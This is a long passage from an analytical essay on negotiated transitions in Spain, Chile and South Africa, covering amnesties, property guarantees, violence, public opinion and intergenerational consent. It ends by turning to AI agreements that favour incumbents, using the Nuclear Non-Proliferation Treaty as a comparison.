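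In Chile, by contrast, the Gini index for income fell from about 57 in 1990 to about 43 in 2022, according to the World Bank. Most of that fall came before Congress replaced the two-seat electoral system in 2015. Wealth is much more concentrated than income. The World Inequality Report 2022 estimated that the richest 1% of Chileans owned about half of the country's wealth. Wealth estimates are less reliable than income estimates because rich people can hold assets abroad or through companies.

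These figures describe the outcome but cannot by themselves show what caused it. The settlement clearly explains why white South Africans still owned most of the farmland in 1995, since it left them with their titles. But the 2017 audit followed more than twenty years of budgets, court cases and land purchases that could also have affected ownership. Incomes depend on the settlement even less directly. A young man in Soweto may be out of work because of apartheid's schools, bad schools since 1994 or an economy that has barely grown, and the Gini index does not separate these causes.

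Income inequality fell considerably in Chile under a constitution designed to protect the wealthy, so the claim that such constitutions prevent any progress is too strong. Inequality might have fallen further without the appointed senators. Chile and South Africa also both raised spending on the poor without doing much about inherited wealth, since a parliament can fund grants from current taxes without deciding who rightfully owns land. World Bank researchers estimated that in 2010–11 South Africa's taxes, cash grants and public services together reduced its Gini index from 77 to about 60.

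### Powers that elected majorities did not use

Defenders of the settlements reply that critics blame the negotiators for decisions that elected governments made later. The evidence is strongest in South Africa. In 2004 the ANC won 279 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly, twelve more than a two-thirds majority, and governed all nine provinces. For the next five years it could have amended the property clause without the support of any other party, but it did not try. By the time it proposed an amendment in 2021, it had lost its two-thirds majority.

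An amendment may not have been the most urgent need. In 2017 a panel led by the former president Kgalema Motlanthe, which parliament had asked to review the country's laws, reported that paying compensation had not been the most serious obstacle to land reform. It put more weight on corruption, the diversion of land to well-connected people and a lack of political will, and noted that land reform received less than 1 per cent of the national budget.

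In Chile, the same reply is weaker for the early years. The Concertación did not control the Senate, so Aylwin had to negotiate his 1990 tax increase with the moderate right. The Concertación first won a majority in both chambers at the end of 2005, but held it only briefly and passed no major tax reform. In 2014, while the two-seat system was still in force, a left-wing government raised taxes on companies and their owners. In March 2023, a lower house elected under proportional representation narrowly rejected President Boric's more ambitious tax bill. Pinochet's rules cannot explain that vote, except perhaps through their lasting effect on parties and public opinion.

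Critics can answer that a legal power may be very hard to use. If parliament announced a large wealth tax, investors could sell the currency before the first payment was due. Big mining corporations also gained a way out under the ANC government, which, according to the Africa Is a Country extract, allowed them to move their main listings to London and New York. Terreblanche's point about the new elite adds a political obstacle, because fewer people in the cabinet want to tax shares and farms once leading members of the governing party own them.

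This makes it harder to separate the settlement from later policy, because the settlement influenced who would make that policy and the consequences they would face for it. But it does not excuse every later decision. In the 2010s, for example, officials gave state land to their friends, which white landowners' bargaining power in 1993 does not explain.

### Which concessions proved reversible

| Type of concession | Examples | How it fared |
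|---|---|---|
| Ended on a set date | South Africa's shared cabinet and white veto in local councils; Pinochet's command of the army | All gone within about eight years |
| Removable by amendment | Chile's appointed senators and two-seat electoral system | Lasted 15 and 25 years |
| Open to narrow reading by courts | The Chilean and Spanish amnesties | Chile's lost most of its force from 1998; Spain's still blocks trials |
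| Property | Land, companies and fortunes in all three countries | Mostly still in the same hands, or sold by the original owners |

A concession with an end date expires unless someone acts to extend it. By 1998 Pinochet would have needed a constitutional amendment to remain army commander, and he did not have the votes. A veto with no end date lasts until its opponents find the votes to remove it, and the veto itself helps its holders defeat them. So the same people may keep a privilege for decades or lose it within a few years, depending on which side has to win a vote.

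Opponents of a permanent veto usually have to wait until its beneficiaries stop gaining from it. Chile's right gave up the appointed senators when the other side was about to fill those seats. Change can also fail because, as Albertus and Menaldo point out, people who all dislike a constitution may be unable to agree on a replacement. This happened in Chile, where voters rejected two drafts in 15 months.

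Courts can act without such a coalition. A single family with a lawyer could ask Chilean judges to treat a disappearance as a continuing kidnapping, and once the Supreme Court agreed, hundreds of other cases could use the same argument. Litigation depends heavily on the judges, as the different results in Spain show. It also works best against a rule that forbids something, because the judge only has to decline to apply it. To redistribute land, a court has to decide who receives it, how much to compensate the owner and who pays.

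Property differs from the other concessions because no single decision can reverse it. Chile's Congress abolished all the appointed Senate seats with one reform, but South Africa has to deal with farms one at a time, each with its own title, mortgage and history. Many owners today bought their land from the people who originally benefited, and have a better claim to compensation than those people did. A court can occasionally settle a case because the evidence is clear, but few families who did well under a dictatorship left evidence like that. In 2020 a Spanish judge ordered Franco's heirs to hand over his summer estate in Galicia to the state, after finding that the 1941 sale that put it in his name was a sham.

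An end date might not have worked for property. When a shared cabinet ends, its ministers lose the power it gave them. But if South Africa had guaranteed property for only ten years, the owners of mines and farms could have sold up and moved the money abroad before the guarantee expired. The buyers would then have faced the expropriation, and the approaching end date would have discouraged investment. A tax spread over many years, agreed at the start, would have avoided some of these problems, but owners would have had to accept it while they could still resist.

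Constitutional protection also turned a concession to owners' economic power into a right that they could defend in court without showing how they had acquired their property. In Chile, for example, the state gave private users permanent water rights free of charge under Pinochet's Water Code of 1981, and the constitution protects those rights as property. When Congress reformed the code in 2022, it limited new rights to renewable terms of 30 years. Most existing holders kept their rights indefinitely, although they can now lose any they do not use.

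## Whether the concessions bought peace and democracy

Defenders of the settlements claim that without the concessions the old regimes would have kept power or gone to war. Spain, Chile and South Africa all became democracies, and none has returned to dictatorship. That outcome is consistent with the claim, but also with the possibility that the armies were bluffing or that the oppositions were strong enough to win on better terms.

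### Violence during the three transitions

Spain's transition was violent as well as negotiated. *Transición española, violencia y culturas políticas* (Aparicio Rodríguez, 2023) gives the historian Sophie Baby's count of 714 deaths and at least 3,200 violent acts between 1975 and 1982. ETA, an armed Basque separatist group, killed about half of the victims, and police, far-right gangs and small left-wing groups killed most of the others. Even so, Spaniards often remember the transition as a time of agreement, and Sánchez-Cuenca observes in *La violencia terrorista en la transición española a la democracia* that scholars too know it mainly for its pacts.

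The 1977 amnesty did not stop ETA. Nearly all of its prisoners were free by the end of that year, yet ETA killed more than 90 people in 1980, compared with about ten in 1977. Terrorism grew as fewer people joined demonstrations, which fits an old hypothesis that radicals take up arms when a mass movement weakens. If the hypothesis is right, the parties' efforts to keep crowds off the streets may have led to more deaths, though much else changed in those years.

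The army was a real danger to Spain's new democracy. In November 1978 the authorities uncovered Operation Galaxia, a plot to seize the cabinet. One of the plotters, Antonio Tejero, a lieutenant colonel in the militarised Civil Guard, received a seven-month sentence and then returned to duty. On 23 February 1981 he led about 200 men into the lower house of parliament while deputies were voting on a new prime minister, and held them hostage overnight. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets. Most other regional commanders waited or stayed loyal, and shortly after one in the morning the king appeared on television in uniform to defend the constitution. Tejero surrendered on 24 February, and nobody died in the coup attempt.

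Defenders of immunity for Franco's policemen can argue that putting them on trial would have led more officers to join the 1981 coup attempt. Several commanders hesitated that night, and another grievance might have swayed them. But the plotters complained mainly about ETA's killings and regional self-government, and immunity for policemen could not settle either. The case for keeping the immunity became weaker in 1983, when the Supreme Court confirmed or imposed 30-year sentences on the coup leaders Tejero, Milans del Bosch and General Alfonso Armada, and no rising followed. Officers may have had less sympathy for men who had disobeyed the king than for policemen who had obeyed Franco. Still, since the state could imprison generals for rebellion, it could probably have tried policemen for torture.

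Chile's army never attempted a coup after 1990, but it benefited from the possibility of one. After the army's show of force in May 1993, Aylwin proposed a law that would have let perpetrators testify in secret, but withdrew it when relatives of the dead and part of his own coalition objected. In 1995 his successor, Eduardo Frei, asked the state's lawyers to drop the case about the army's cheques to Pinochet's son.

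The army also gave way that year on the imprisonment of Contreras, the former head of the secret police. In May the Supreme Court confirmed his seven-year sentence for the Letelier murder. He avoided prison for months with military help, but entered Punta Peuco in October while Pinochet was still army commander. Officers may have considered the case exceptional because the amnesty excluded it, but the army was still unwilling to fight for one of the dictatorship's most powerful men.

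Far more people died in South Africa. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, political violence killed about 15,000 people during the negotiations between 1990 and 1994, up from 3,500 between 1984 and 1989. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 1994* counts 3,521 deaths in the first ten months of 1993. It attributes the overwhelming majority to conflict between supporters of the ANC and the Inkatha Freedom Party (IFP), a mainly Zulu party led by Mangosuthu Buthelezi. It also reports allegations that a "third force" of security agents and right-wing extremists was provoking much of the violence.

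Progress in the talks could make the violence worse. When the parties announced the election date in July 1993, the monthly death toll rose from 267 to 605, according to Coleman's *A Crime Against Humanity*. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission reported that conflict in KwaZulu-Natal, where the IFP was strongest, intensified until it reached two and a half times its earlier level in the month of the election.

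The IFP refused to take part in the election until 19 April 1994, eight days before the vote. Buthelezi announced that it would take part after the ANC and the government promised to protect the Zulu king's position and send the remaining disputes to international mediation. Human Rights Watch found that violence decreased dramatically after his announcement, and Coleman describes an abrupt decline after the election. Monitors counted 2,687 political deaths in 1994 and 1,195 in 1995. The promised mediation never took place, but the IFP had seats in the national cabinet and led the provincial government, and it did not resume fighting on the earlier scale.

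This is the best evidence from the three countries that a concession saved lives, but the concession was a share of power. The property clause and the amnesty for policemen had little to do with the fighting between the ANC and the IFP. Some of the most useful concessions also gave away little. Constand Viljoen, a former head of the defence force, had been organising armed Afrikaners who wanted their own state. He entered the election after a right-wing armed expedition to the black homeland of Bophuthatswana ended in humiliation and the ANC agreed to a council to study his idea. The council met for several years, but no Afrikaner state resulted.

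In all three transitions, the regime's army and the opposition avoided a full-scale war, which is usually what people mean when they call these transitions peaceful. But agreements between leaders did little to restrain armed groups that had not accepted them.

### Countries that conceded less

The Greek colonels fell in July 1974, after they backed a coup in Cyprus and Turkey invaded the island. Senior officers asked civilians to take over. The new government tried the junta's leaders and commuted three death sentences to life imprisonment. Officers loyal to the junta plotted a coup in February 1975, but the government arrested them before they could act. *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) credits the widely reported trial with discrediting the military and helping to end its interventions in politics.

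In Portugal, junior officers overthrew the dictatorship in April 1974, so its rulers had no army to back them in negotiations. Over the next year and a half, the authorities dismissed or suspended thousands of officials and nationalised the banks, while farm labourers occupied large estates. Factions of the armed forces attempted risings in March and November 1975, but few people died. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo 2014) argues that the military accepted democracy because the main left-wing alliance excluded the Communists, who threatened to expropriate the old elite. Later governments reinstated many of the officials and, through ordinary politics, returned much of the land to its owners, whereas Spain's landowners had never lost theirs.

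Argentina's experience better supports those who defend the concessions. In 1985, after the country's defeat in the Falklands, a court convicted five of the nine junta members on trial. In December 1986, as prosecutors moved on to other officers, Congress set a deadline for new cases. Dancy and colleagues note that this unintentionally increased the number of claims. Officers rebelled at Easter 1987 to demand an end to the trials, and within two months Congress had protected most lower-ranking officers from prosecution on the ground that they had followed orders.

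Prosecutions can therefore provoke even a defeated army, and Aylwin had reason to fear Chile's, which was much stronger. But the Argentine concession did not end the revolts. Officers rebelled twice in 1988 and again in December 1990, when loyal troops crushed a bloodier revolt. President Carlos Menem still pardoned the imprisoned commanders later that month. Congress annulled the two laws in 2003, and the Supreme Court struck them down in 2005. Courts have since convicted more than a thousand people, and the army has not rebelled.

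Greece, Argentina and Portugal are not close matches for Chile. The Greek and Argentine juntas had failed in war, and Portugal's army had turned against the dictatorship, whereas Pinochet left the presidency with a united army and the support of more than two-fifths of Chilean voters. The fact that Greece jailed its colonels in 1975 is therefore weak evidence that Aylwin could have jailed Pinochet in 1990. Spain under the Socialists is a better comparison, since by the mid-1980s the government had a large majority and the army's coup had failed.

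### Who was in the room

In 29 of the list's 45 attempted pacts since 1974, the two sides reached an agreement and the country became more democratic. In seven they agreed but democracy did not follow, and in nine the talks collapsed. The study measured democracy on an index from 0 to 1, and counted a rise of 0.15 within three years as full democratisation and a rise of 0.10 as partial.

It then compared combinations of conditions: whether a trade union or the Catholic Church took part, how old the opposition parties were, and whether a party, the army or one man ran the regime. Democracy followed all 16 negotiations in which a union took part. Without a union, talks usually succeeded if a party dictatorship faced long-established opposition parties or if the Church took part, though talks in Congo and Ivory Coast failed despite the Church's involvement. The union cases and the party-dictatorship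 cases together make up 69 per cent of the successes.

Unions help make both sides' promises credible, because they can strike if the rulers break their word and their leaders can usually make members keep to an agreement. However, the study cannot show whether guarantees to the old regime were necessary, because its definition of a successful pact requires them.

### What followed trials and amnesties

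Dancy and colleagues studied 111 democratic transitions in 89 countries between 1970 and 2010. Courts prosecuted at least one agent of the old regime in 66 of them, and 41 included at least one amnesty for such agents. Twenty-eight transitions had both and 32 had neither.

The researchers first tested the warning that trials provoke bloodshed and found no increase in mass killings of civilians in the year after new prosecutions. In countries with civil wars, amnesties may have reduced such killings, but the evidence was weak. The test covers only part of what the defenders feared, because the data include only armed groups or governments that killed at least 25 civilians in a year and would miss a barracks revolt like the one in Argentina in 1987.

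To measure longer-term outcomes, the study used two scales from 0 to 8, where higher is better. One covers political imprisonment, torture, unlawful killing and disappearance, and the other covers civil and political rights such as free speech, assembly, movement and elections. The researchers compared different years within each transition. They also weighted the cases so that countries with trials or amnesties resembled those without them in factors such as earlier repression and how the old regime fell.

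Ten more prosecutions were associated with an improvement of about 0.3 points on the scale of physical abuse, and ten more guilty verdicts with about 0.6 points. A civil war worsened the score by about 1.4 points. Amnesties had no clear connection with physical abuse, but each additional amnesty was associated with a rise of about 0.14 points in civil and political rights. The researchers' explanation is that a government with less to fear from the old rulers has less reason to ban parties or restrict protest.

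This only slightly supports the amnesties in Spain and Chile. Because the method compares years within a transition, its estimate depends mostly on countries that added amnesties after becoming democratic. Argentina, for example, passed eight between 1983 and 1990. Chile's single amnesty decree was already in force when democracy began, so Chile can contribute little to the estimate.

Some of the same researchers have since reported a different result. In OpenGlobalRights' *New trends in transitional justice*, Dancy, Kathryn Sikkink and two colleagues use a larger database that runs to 2020, and write that amnesties "do not improve human rights protections or promote participatory democracy". They still link prosecutions to less repression, but also to more political polarisation and tighter restrictions on civil society organisations. In 99 countries affected by civil war, holding ten trials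 was associated with a roughly 25 per cent lower probability of renewed fighting after ten years of peace. Amnesties did not seem to lower that probability.

The two findings could both be true, because one concerns whether the law permits protest and the other whether people take part in politics. But the earlier benefit was small, and researchers who reported it no longer rely on it, so defenders can hardly rely on it either.

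In *Does Transitional Justice Work?*, Olsen, Payne and Reiter (2009) examined 91 transitions and found that trials and amnesties together improved democracy and human rights, but neither did so alone. They suggested that after a negotiated exit an amnesty protects the new government until it is secure enough to begin trials, which is roughly what happened in Chile. All three later co-wrote the 2019 article, which found no such benefit from the combination. Because the results change this much with the data and the method, they are a poor basis for advising a particular government.

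Research on civil wars is more favorable to amnesties, although rebels who lay down their weapons are in a different position from rulers who leave office. Mallinder's review, *Amnesties and Inclusive Political Settlements* (2018), finds that most studies associate amnesties in negotiated peace settlements with more lasting peace. One of these studies, by Dancy, found no such effect when the amnesty covered atrocities or other serious human rights violations. Spain's police clauses and Chile's decree covered torture, so this evidence gives them little support, even by analogy.

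### Whether guarantees protected the rulers

An outgoing ruler cares most about what will happen to him. Albertus and Menaldo recorded whether the last dictator before each of 113 democratic transitions between 1875 and 2004 suffered exile, imprisonment or death within a year of losing office. This happened to five of 54 rulers (9 per cent) where the new democracy had a holdover constitution, and to 14 of 59 (24 per cent) where it did not.

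The difference of about 15 percentage points remained when Albertus and Menaldo adjusted for the country's wealth, civil war, the ruler's time in office and other factors. A strong dictator might both impose a constitution and escape punishment for reasons unrelated to it, so they again used instrumental variables, this time how long the state had existed and how effective the legislature had been under the dictatorship. But an effective legislature could also protect a former ruler directly, by leaving him with an organised party, which would undermine the method.

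A single year is also a short test, so Pinochet counts as unpunished even though British police arrested him eight years after he left the presidency. The data list Suárez as Spain's last "dictator," although he later won two free elections. South Africa is missing from these data too.

The study weakens the claim that such guarantees are worthless once power has changed hands. But it includes only rulers whose countries became democratic. It therefore cannot show how many others stayed in power because nobody offered them safety, or how many of these 113 rulers would have left without a guarantee.

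### Why successful pacts may mislead

Rulers negotiate pacts when the opposition can both cause them trouble and keep a promise, and such an opposition may bring about democracy even without a pact. The invented figures below show how this can make a comparison of countries with and without pacts misleading.

| | Became democratic after a pact | Became democratic without a pact |
|---|---|---|
| Well-organised opposition | 24 of 30 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
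| Weak opposition | 3 of 10 (30%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All countries | 27 of 40 (68%) | 17 of 40 (43%) |

A pact makes no difference to a country's result, whether its opposition is well organised or weak. Countries with pacts do 25 percentage points better in the totals in the bottom row only because most pacts are in countries where democracy was likely anyway.

Selection can also hide a benefit. If governments grant amnesties mainly where the army is most dangerous, countries with amnesties may have more coups and repression afterwards even if every amnesty helped. Researchers can adjust for wealth or past repression, but nobody has a good measure of how close an army was to mutiny.

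Decisions that a regime made years before the talks can matter too. *Preemptive multipartism and democratic transitions* (Skigin and Pérez-Liñán, 2025) argues that dictators who give opposition parties seats in the legislature prevent a revolt now but have less to lose from a free election later. Suppose the opposition would win 60 per cent of the seats in a free election, but would lose the equivalent of 20 per cent by revolting to get one. The rulers can then prevent a revolt by giving it 40 per cent. If they also lose the equivalent of 25 per cent through repression, they give up 65 per cent in total by staying in power and only 60 per cent by allowing a free election, so they do better by allowing one.

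In data on Latin America from 1945 to 2010, dictatorships with more parties in the legislature were more likely to become democratic. A regime that agrees to talks may therefore already be close to giving up power. Observers may credit the amnesty or the veto in the final agreement with a change that earlier concessions had made likely.

To separate the effect of a concession from the conditions that produced it, researchers would need to compare countries with similar armies and oppositions but different terms, and include regimes that refused to negotiate. This would require a record of each side's strength before the talks and of exactly what each conceded. Countries that later removed a concession provide a partial test. Argentina's trials since 2003 and Chile's since the late 1990s led to no coup, so neither country still needed its amnesty to keep the peace. But both armies had changed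 by then, so the trials don't establish what the armies would have done if officers had been tried in 1987 or 1990.

For a single country, the most useful evidence would be what commanders said to one another in private. Minutes or orders might show which units would have joined an uprising and which terms the rulers had decided they could accept. Aylwin gave up trials unnecessarily if Pinochet's generals had expected to lose the amnesty and planned no response, but his caution probably saved Chile's democracy if they had drawn up orders to arrest him.

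## Whether those who bore the cost accepted it

Even if the old regimes would have accepted nothing less, the people harmed by the concessions may not have agreed to them. Defenders point out that voters approved the settlements, usually by large majorities. But a voter may approve terms because she thinks they are right, or only because she expects something worse if the talks fail. Once the army is no longer dangerous, a voter who gave way to the threat has lost her main reason for leaving the terms alone, though one who thought them right will still want to keep them.

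### What was on the ballot

| Vote | Choice | Result | Place of the concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, December 1976 | Yes or no to an elected parliament | 94% yes | Parliament passed the amnesty ten months later |
| Spain, December 1978 | Yes or no to the whole constitution | 88% yes | Monarchy included; amnesty already in force |
| Chile, July 1989 | Yes or no to 54 amendments | 86% yes | Some vetoes weakened, others kept; amnesty not mentioned |
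| South Africa, March 1992 | Yes or no to continued negotiations (white voters only) | 69% yes | Negotiators had not yet agreed on terms |
| South Africa, April 1994 | Political parties | ANC 63% | Amnesty and property clause already in the interim constitution |

Voters could not accept or reject immunity separately in any of these votes. In 1976 Spaniards could vote for Suárez's reform or for keeping Franco's institutions. Those who wanted a clean break could only abstain, as the opposition advised, but about 78 per cent of the electorate voted. In 1978 a majority against the constitution would have left the amnesty in force, so a vote for the constitution is poor evidence of support for the amnesty. Fewer than half of Basque voters took part, but this is no evidence of opposition to the amnesty. The Basque Nationalist Party, which had voted for the amnesty, recommended abstention because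 it objected to how the constitution treated historic Basque rights.

Chileans who hated Pinochet's constitution had good reason to vote yes in the 1989 referendum on amending it, because a no would have left it unchanged. The result shows that voters wanted fewer restrictions on elected governments, but not that they accepted the ones that remained. That December, 55 per cent voted for Aylwin, whose coalition's programme promised to repeal the amnesty. People choose a president for many reasons, but if that vote is evidence about the amnesty, it counts against the claim that Chileans consented to it.

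De Klerk called the 1992 referendum after his party lost a by-election to the Conservative Party, which opposed the negotiations. His victory weakened the hardliners and showed that most white voters would accept a negotiated end to their monopoly on power. But the settlement would later protect these voters' farms and jobs, while Black South Africans, who would bear most of its cost, could not vote in the referendum.

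Nearly 20 million people voted in South Africa's 1994 election, most of them for the first time. Every party with a chance of governing had accepted the interim constitution. The Pan Africanist Congress, which demanded the return of the land, won just over 1 per cent, and AZAPO, which later challenged the amnesty in court, boycotted the election. Voters who wanted land reform could reasonably prefer the ANC, which was about to govern and had promised to redistribute 30 per cent of farmland within five years, so the small vote for the Pan Africanist Congress does not show that everyone else was content to leave the land with its owners.

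A referendum on the amnesty alone would have been better evidence of what the public wanted. But the victims would have been too few to change the result, and people who think only victims can waive their claims would not accept a majority vote as consent.

### What South Africans thought of the amnesty

In *Truth, justice, and reconciliation* (2002), the American political scientist James Gibson used an experiment to find out what would make an amnesty seem fair. His national survey from that period, completed in early 2001, covered roughly 3,700 people, according to his article *Truth, Reconciliation, and the Creation of a Human Rights Culture*. Respondents heard a short story about a perpetrator who received amnesty, then judged whether this was fair. Gibson randomly assigned people different versions of the story, so he could attribute differences in their answers to the details he had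 changed.

He varied four details, each representing a kind of justice:

- whether the victims received compensation;
- whether they had a chance to tell their story;
- whether the perpetrator apologised;
- whether the people around him shamed him.

Gibson concludes that compensation, a hearing and an apology made amnesty seem fairer, but that shaming did not. Most respondents still thought the amnesty was unfair. The real process offered victims a hearing but did not guarantee an apology, and the government had paid only small interim grants by the time the survey ended.

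The experiment measures whether respondents thought an amnesty was fair, not whether they consented to it. A respondent could think an amnesty unfair and still prefer it to a civil war, as many supporters of the settlement did. Most respondents were also judging a stranger's loss. The political scientist David Backer surveyed 153 people in Cape Town who had suffered abuses themselves. He first surveyed them in 2002–03 and went back to them in 2008, so he could follow changes of mind that two separate samples might have concealed.

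In the first round, surprisingly many of these victims approved of the conditional amnesty, and many acknowledged the practical reasons for it. By 2008 their approval had fallen sharply. They were more inclined to see the amnesty as unfair, were less satisfied with how much of the truth had come out, and wanted more accountability, even at the risk of instability. This suggests that much of their earlier approval was acceptance of a bargain they expected to benefit from.

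The change did not appear to stem from what respondents knew and thought about the government's decisions on prosecutions and pardons in those years. Backer's sample was small and came from one city, so it cannot show how victims elsewhere felt. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that victims consented once, in the 1990s, and that the matter was then closed. Revkin, Alrababah and Myrick, reviewing studies from several countries, also report that well-known measures, including some of South Africa's, failed to bring about peace or reconciliation and sometimes retraumatised the people they were meant to help.

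The most recent national figures come from *SA Reconciliation Barometer* (Lefko-Everett, 2025), which is based on face-to-face interviews with 2,006 people. Of these, 59 per cent agreed that perpetrators of apartheid-era abuses should still be prosecuted, and 21 per cent disagreed. The government should spend more on investigating unsolved cases, according to 58 per cent. But 64 per cent also agreed that South Africans should try to forget about apartheid and move forward together. Since 59 and 64 per cent add up to 123 per cent, at least 23 per cent of respondents must have supported both prosecution and moving on.

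Support for forgetting fell from 76 per cent in 2003 to 64 per cent in 2013, then rose to 71 per cent in 2023, so the figures do not show a steady loss of patience. Lefko-Everett reports that 63 per cent of those surveyed also thought black people should be repaid in some way for colonialism and apartheid, and 58 per cent supported the principle of a wealth tax to fund compensation. Respondents were not endorsing a particular tax rate, but their answers show that most South Africans do not regard the distribution of property that the settlement left in place as final.

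### Spanish opinion thirty years later

In April 2008, a few months after Spain's first memory law, the state polling institute CIS interviewed 2,936 adults about the civil war and the dictatorship. In *Determinants of Attitudes towards Transitional Justice* (2011), Aguilar, Balcells and Cebolla found clear support among them for trying officials who had violated human rights under Franco. Opinion was more evenly divided on an independent truth commission, and about 16 per cent did not know whether they wanted one. The responses to the two questions are not strictly comparable, because the commission question had no neutral answer.

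The researchers asked respondents whether the dictatorship had arrested, imprisoned, dismissed, fined or exiled them or a relative, or executed a relative. Those who reported such persecution had odds of supporting a truth commission about 2.3 times as high as those of otherwise similar people. For example, if half of the comparison group supported a commission, about 70 per cent of those reporting persecution would. The effect was about as strong among the young as among the old.

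Opinions on trials followed a different pattern. Respondents whose families had sympathised with the Republic were more likely to support trials than those whose families had been divided. On the published estimates, having a relative persecuted under Franco made people over their early forties more likely to want trials and younger people less likely, so it had no overall effect. Support for trials fell with age among people without a persecuted relative, but hardly fell among those with one. Aguilar and colleagues suggest that the desire for revenge fades faster across generations than the desire to see victims compensated and recognised.

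The researchers had expected older people to be more cautious because they remembered the war or the dictatorship and feared reprisals or renewed conflict. Consistent with this, older people in small towns, where neighbours know one another's families, were especially reluctant to support a truth commission, but the difference between small towns and cities disappeared once the researchers controlled for politics and religion. A separate Spanish survey study, *The Emotional Underpinnings of Attitudes toward Transitional Justice*, found that people who felt fear or anger towards the old regime wanted stronger measures against it. Fear may therefore keep some people quiet and make others want justice.

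Opinion in the 1970s is hard to judge because many people kept silent about the past. *Las actitudes de los españoles ante las medidas de justicia transicional* (Aguilar, Balcells and Cebolla, 2011) compares the 2008 answers with older surveys. In 2008, fewer people claimed not to know which side their family had been on in the war, and more acknowledged a connection with the losing side. The paper suggests this was partly because people had become less afraid to be honest. Even then, 30.5 per cent agreed that Spaniards were still afraid to talk about the past. If people were hiding their own family's history from an interviewer, their failure to demand trials in 1977 is weak evidence that they did not want any.

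The survey does not show that Spaniards had turned against the transition, since 40 per cent of respondents chose it from a list as the most important event in the country's history. Half of all respondents also thought that democracy should annul the dictatorship's political trials, which the 2007 law had not done. People can be proud of the transition and still want to change what it left behind, although politicians who defend the amnesty often treat criticism of it as an attack on the whole transition.

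In October 2025, a CIS poll found that about 21 per cent of Spaniards thought the Franco years had been good or very good for the country, while about two-thirds thought they had been bad or very bad. Some opponents of trials may therefore think there is little to punish, in which case they support the old regime rather than accept a compromise with it.

### Chilean opinion on the coup and on pardons

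The share of Chileans who thought the armed forces had been right to overthrow the government in 1973 rose from 16 per cent in 2013 to 36 per cent in 2023, according to the polling firm CERC-Mori. The increase followed the protests of 2019, growing public concern about crime and a fierce argument over the constitution, any of which may have made military order more attractive. Fear of another coup is an unlikely explanation, since the army was not threatening anyone in 2023.

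But when the firm Criteria polled Chileans, 59 per cent opposed pardons for soldiers convicted of human rights violations and 30 per cent supported them (Del Valle 2026, *Kast ante los indultos*). In September 2026 the justice minister, Rabat, said he had received more than a hundred requests for pardons, most of them for crimes committed in 1973. Some respondents who opposed pardons might still let a dying prisoner serve his sentence at home, so the poll doesn't measure support for every proposal before Congress. It does show that most Chileans still favour punishment more than thirty years after the dictatorship, when supporting it no longer carries the risk that Aylwin feared.

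### People too young to have agreed

By late 2026, anyone who had voted in either of Spain's referendums was at least 65, anyone who had voted in Chile's 1989 plebiscite was at least 55, and anyone who had voted in South Africa's 1994 election was at least 50. Most South Africans alive today were too young to vote in 1994 or had not been born. Even if the original voters had fully consented, anyone defending these settlements would still have to explain why that consent binds people who never had a choice.

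In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the philosopher David Hume rejected the traditional view that people consent by staying in a country and using its institutions. He argued that a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day cannot realistically leave, so staying does not show consent. He compared the labourer to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and could get off only by jumping into the sea. A farm worker's daughter in Limpopo is in much the same position towards a property settlement that politicians reached before she was born.

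In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated from mortality tables that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, so the living may owe something for what they inherit. He also warned that if all laws expired together, nobody could rely on property or contracts. He preferred to assume that people assent to a law if they do not repeal it.

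Madison's first point has some force in these cases. A South African born in 2000 inherited the vote and a country that had avoided a full-scale war, and the guarantees of 1993 may have helped secure both. That gives her a reason to respect the promise not to reopen the conflict by force. It is a weaker reason to accept that one family should own a farm and another should not, because the benefits and burdens of the settlement fell on different people.

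His argument about repeal depends on how easily a majority can act. It fails for Chile in the 1990s, when appointed senators could block changes to the law. It works better for Spain, where an ordinary parliamentary majority could have repealed the amnesty at any time since 1977, and for South Africa between 2004 and 2009, when the ANC had enough votes to amend the property clause. Even in these cases, a government may leave a law alone because it has other priorities or repeal would achieve little in court.

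People born later have more reason to object to the property settlement than to the amnesty, because unequal property affects them directly. If the state removed a family from its land in 1950, a great-granddaughter born in 2020 may grow up poor in a crowded township because of it. Her grandparents could have agreed in 1994 to give up their own claim to the farm, but they could hardly accept a worse school on her behalf.

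Later generations may find it easier to reopen a settlement because they are less afraid. In Spain, Aguilar and colleagues give much of the credit for the renewed debate after 2000 to the "grandchildren of the war", who did not share their parents' fear and guilt. But later generations may also know less about what happened. Lefko-Everett found that younger South Africans reported knowing less about apartheid and the transition than their elders, and that the gap was widening. Survey respondents most often named poverty and inequality as the biggest obstacle to reconciliation.

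## AI agreements and proposals that leave incumbents in place

Most AI agreements are so recent that the people who will live under them can still try to change the terms. So far those terms favour incumbents, the parties already in a strong position when an agreement is made. Some rules grandfather incumbents, which means exempting them from requirements that bind newcomers. Others apply to everyone but require little of the leading parties. People who want an AI treaty often cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a much older agreement that grandfathered five countries.

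### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that condition. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only as a country without nuclear weapons, and has never joined.

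Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, all members except the five recognised nuclear states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept international inspections of their civilian nuclear industry. In return, the five promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. Members that can share civilian nuclear technology must do so. Article VI commits every member to negotiate "in good faith" towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. Amendments need the votes of all five nuclear states, so any of them can block a change to its own privileges.

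The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was originally guaranteed to last only 25 years, after which a majority of its members would decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so countries without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to make each renewal depend on progress towards disarmament.

Many non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) now say that its five nuclear-armed members broke their side of the bargain. The treaty's latest review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the Iran war, but also the five's resistance to serious disarmament talks. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that none of the five can credibly claim to comply with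 Article VI. He points out that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February and that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating reductions.

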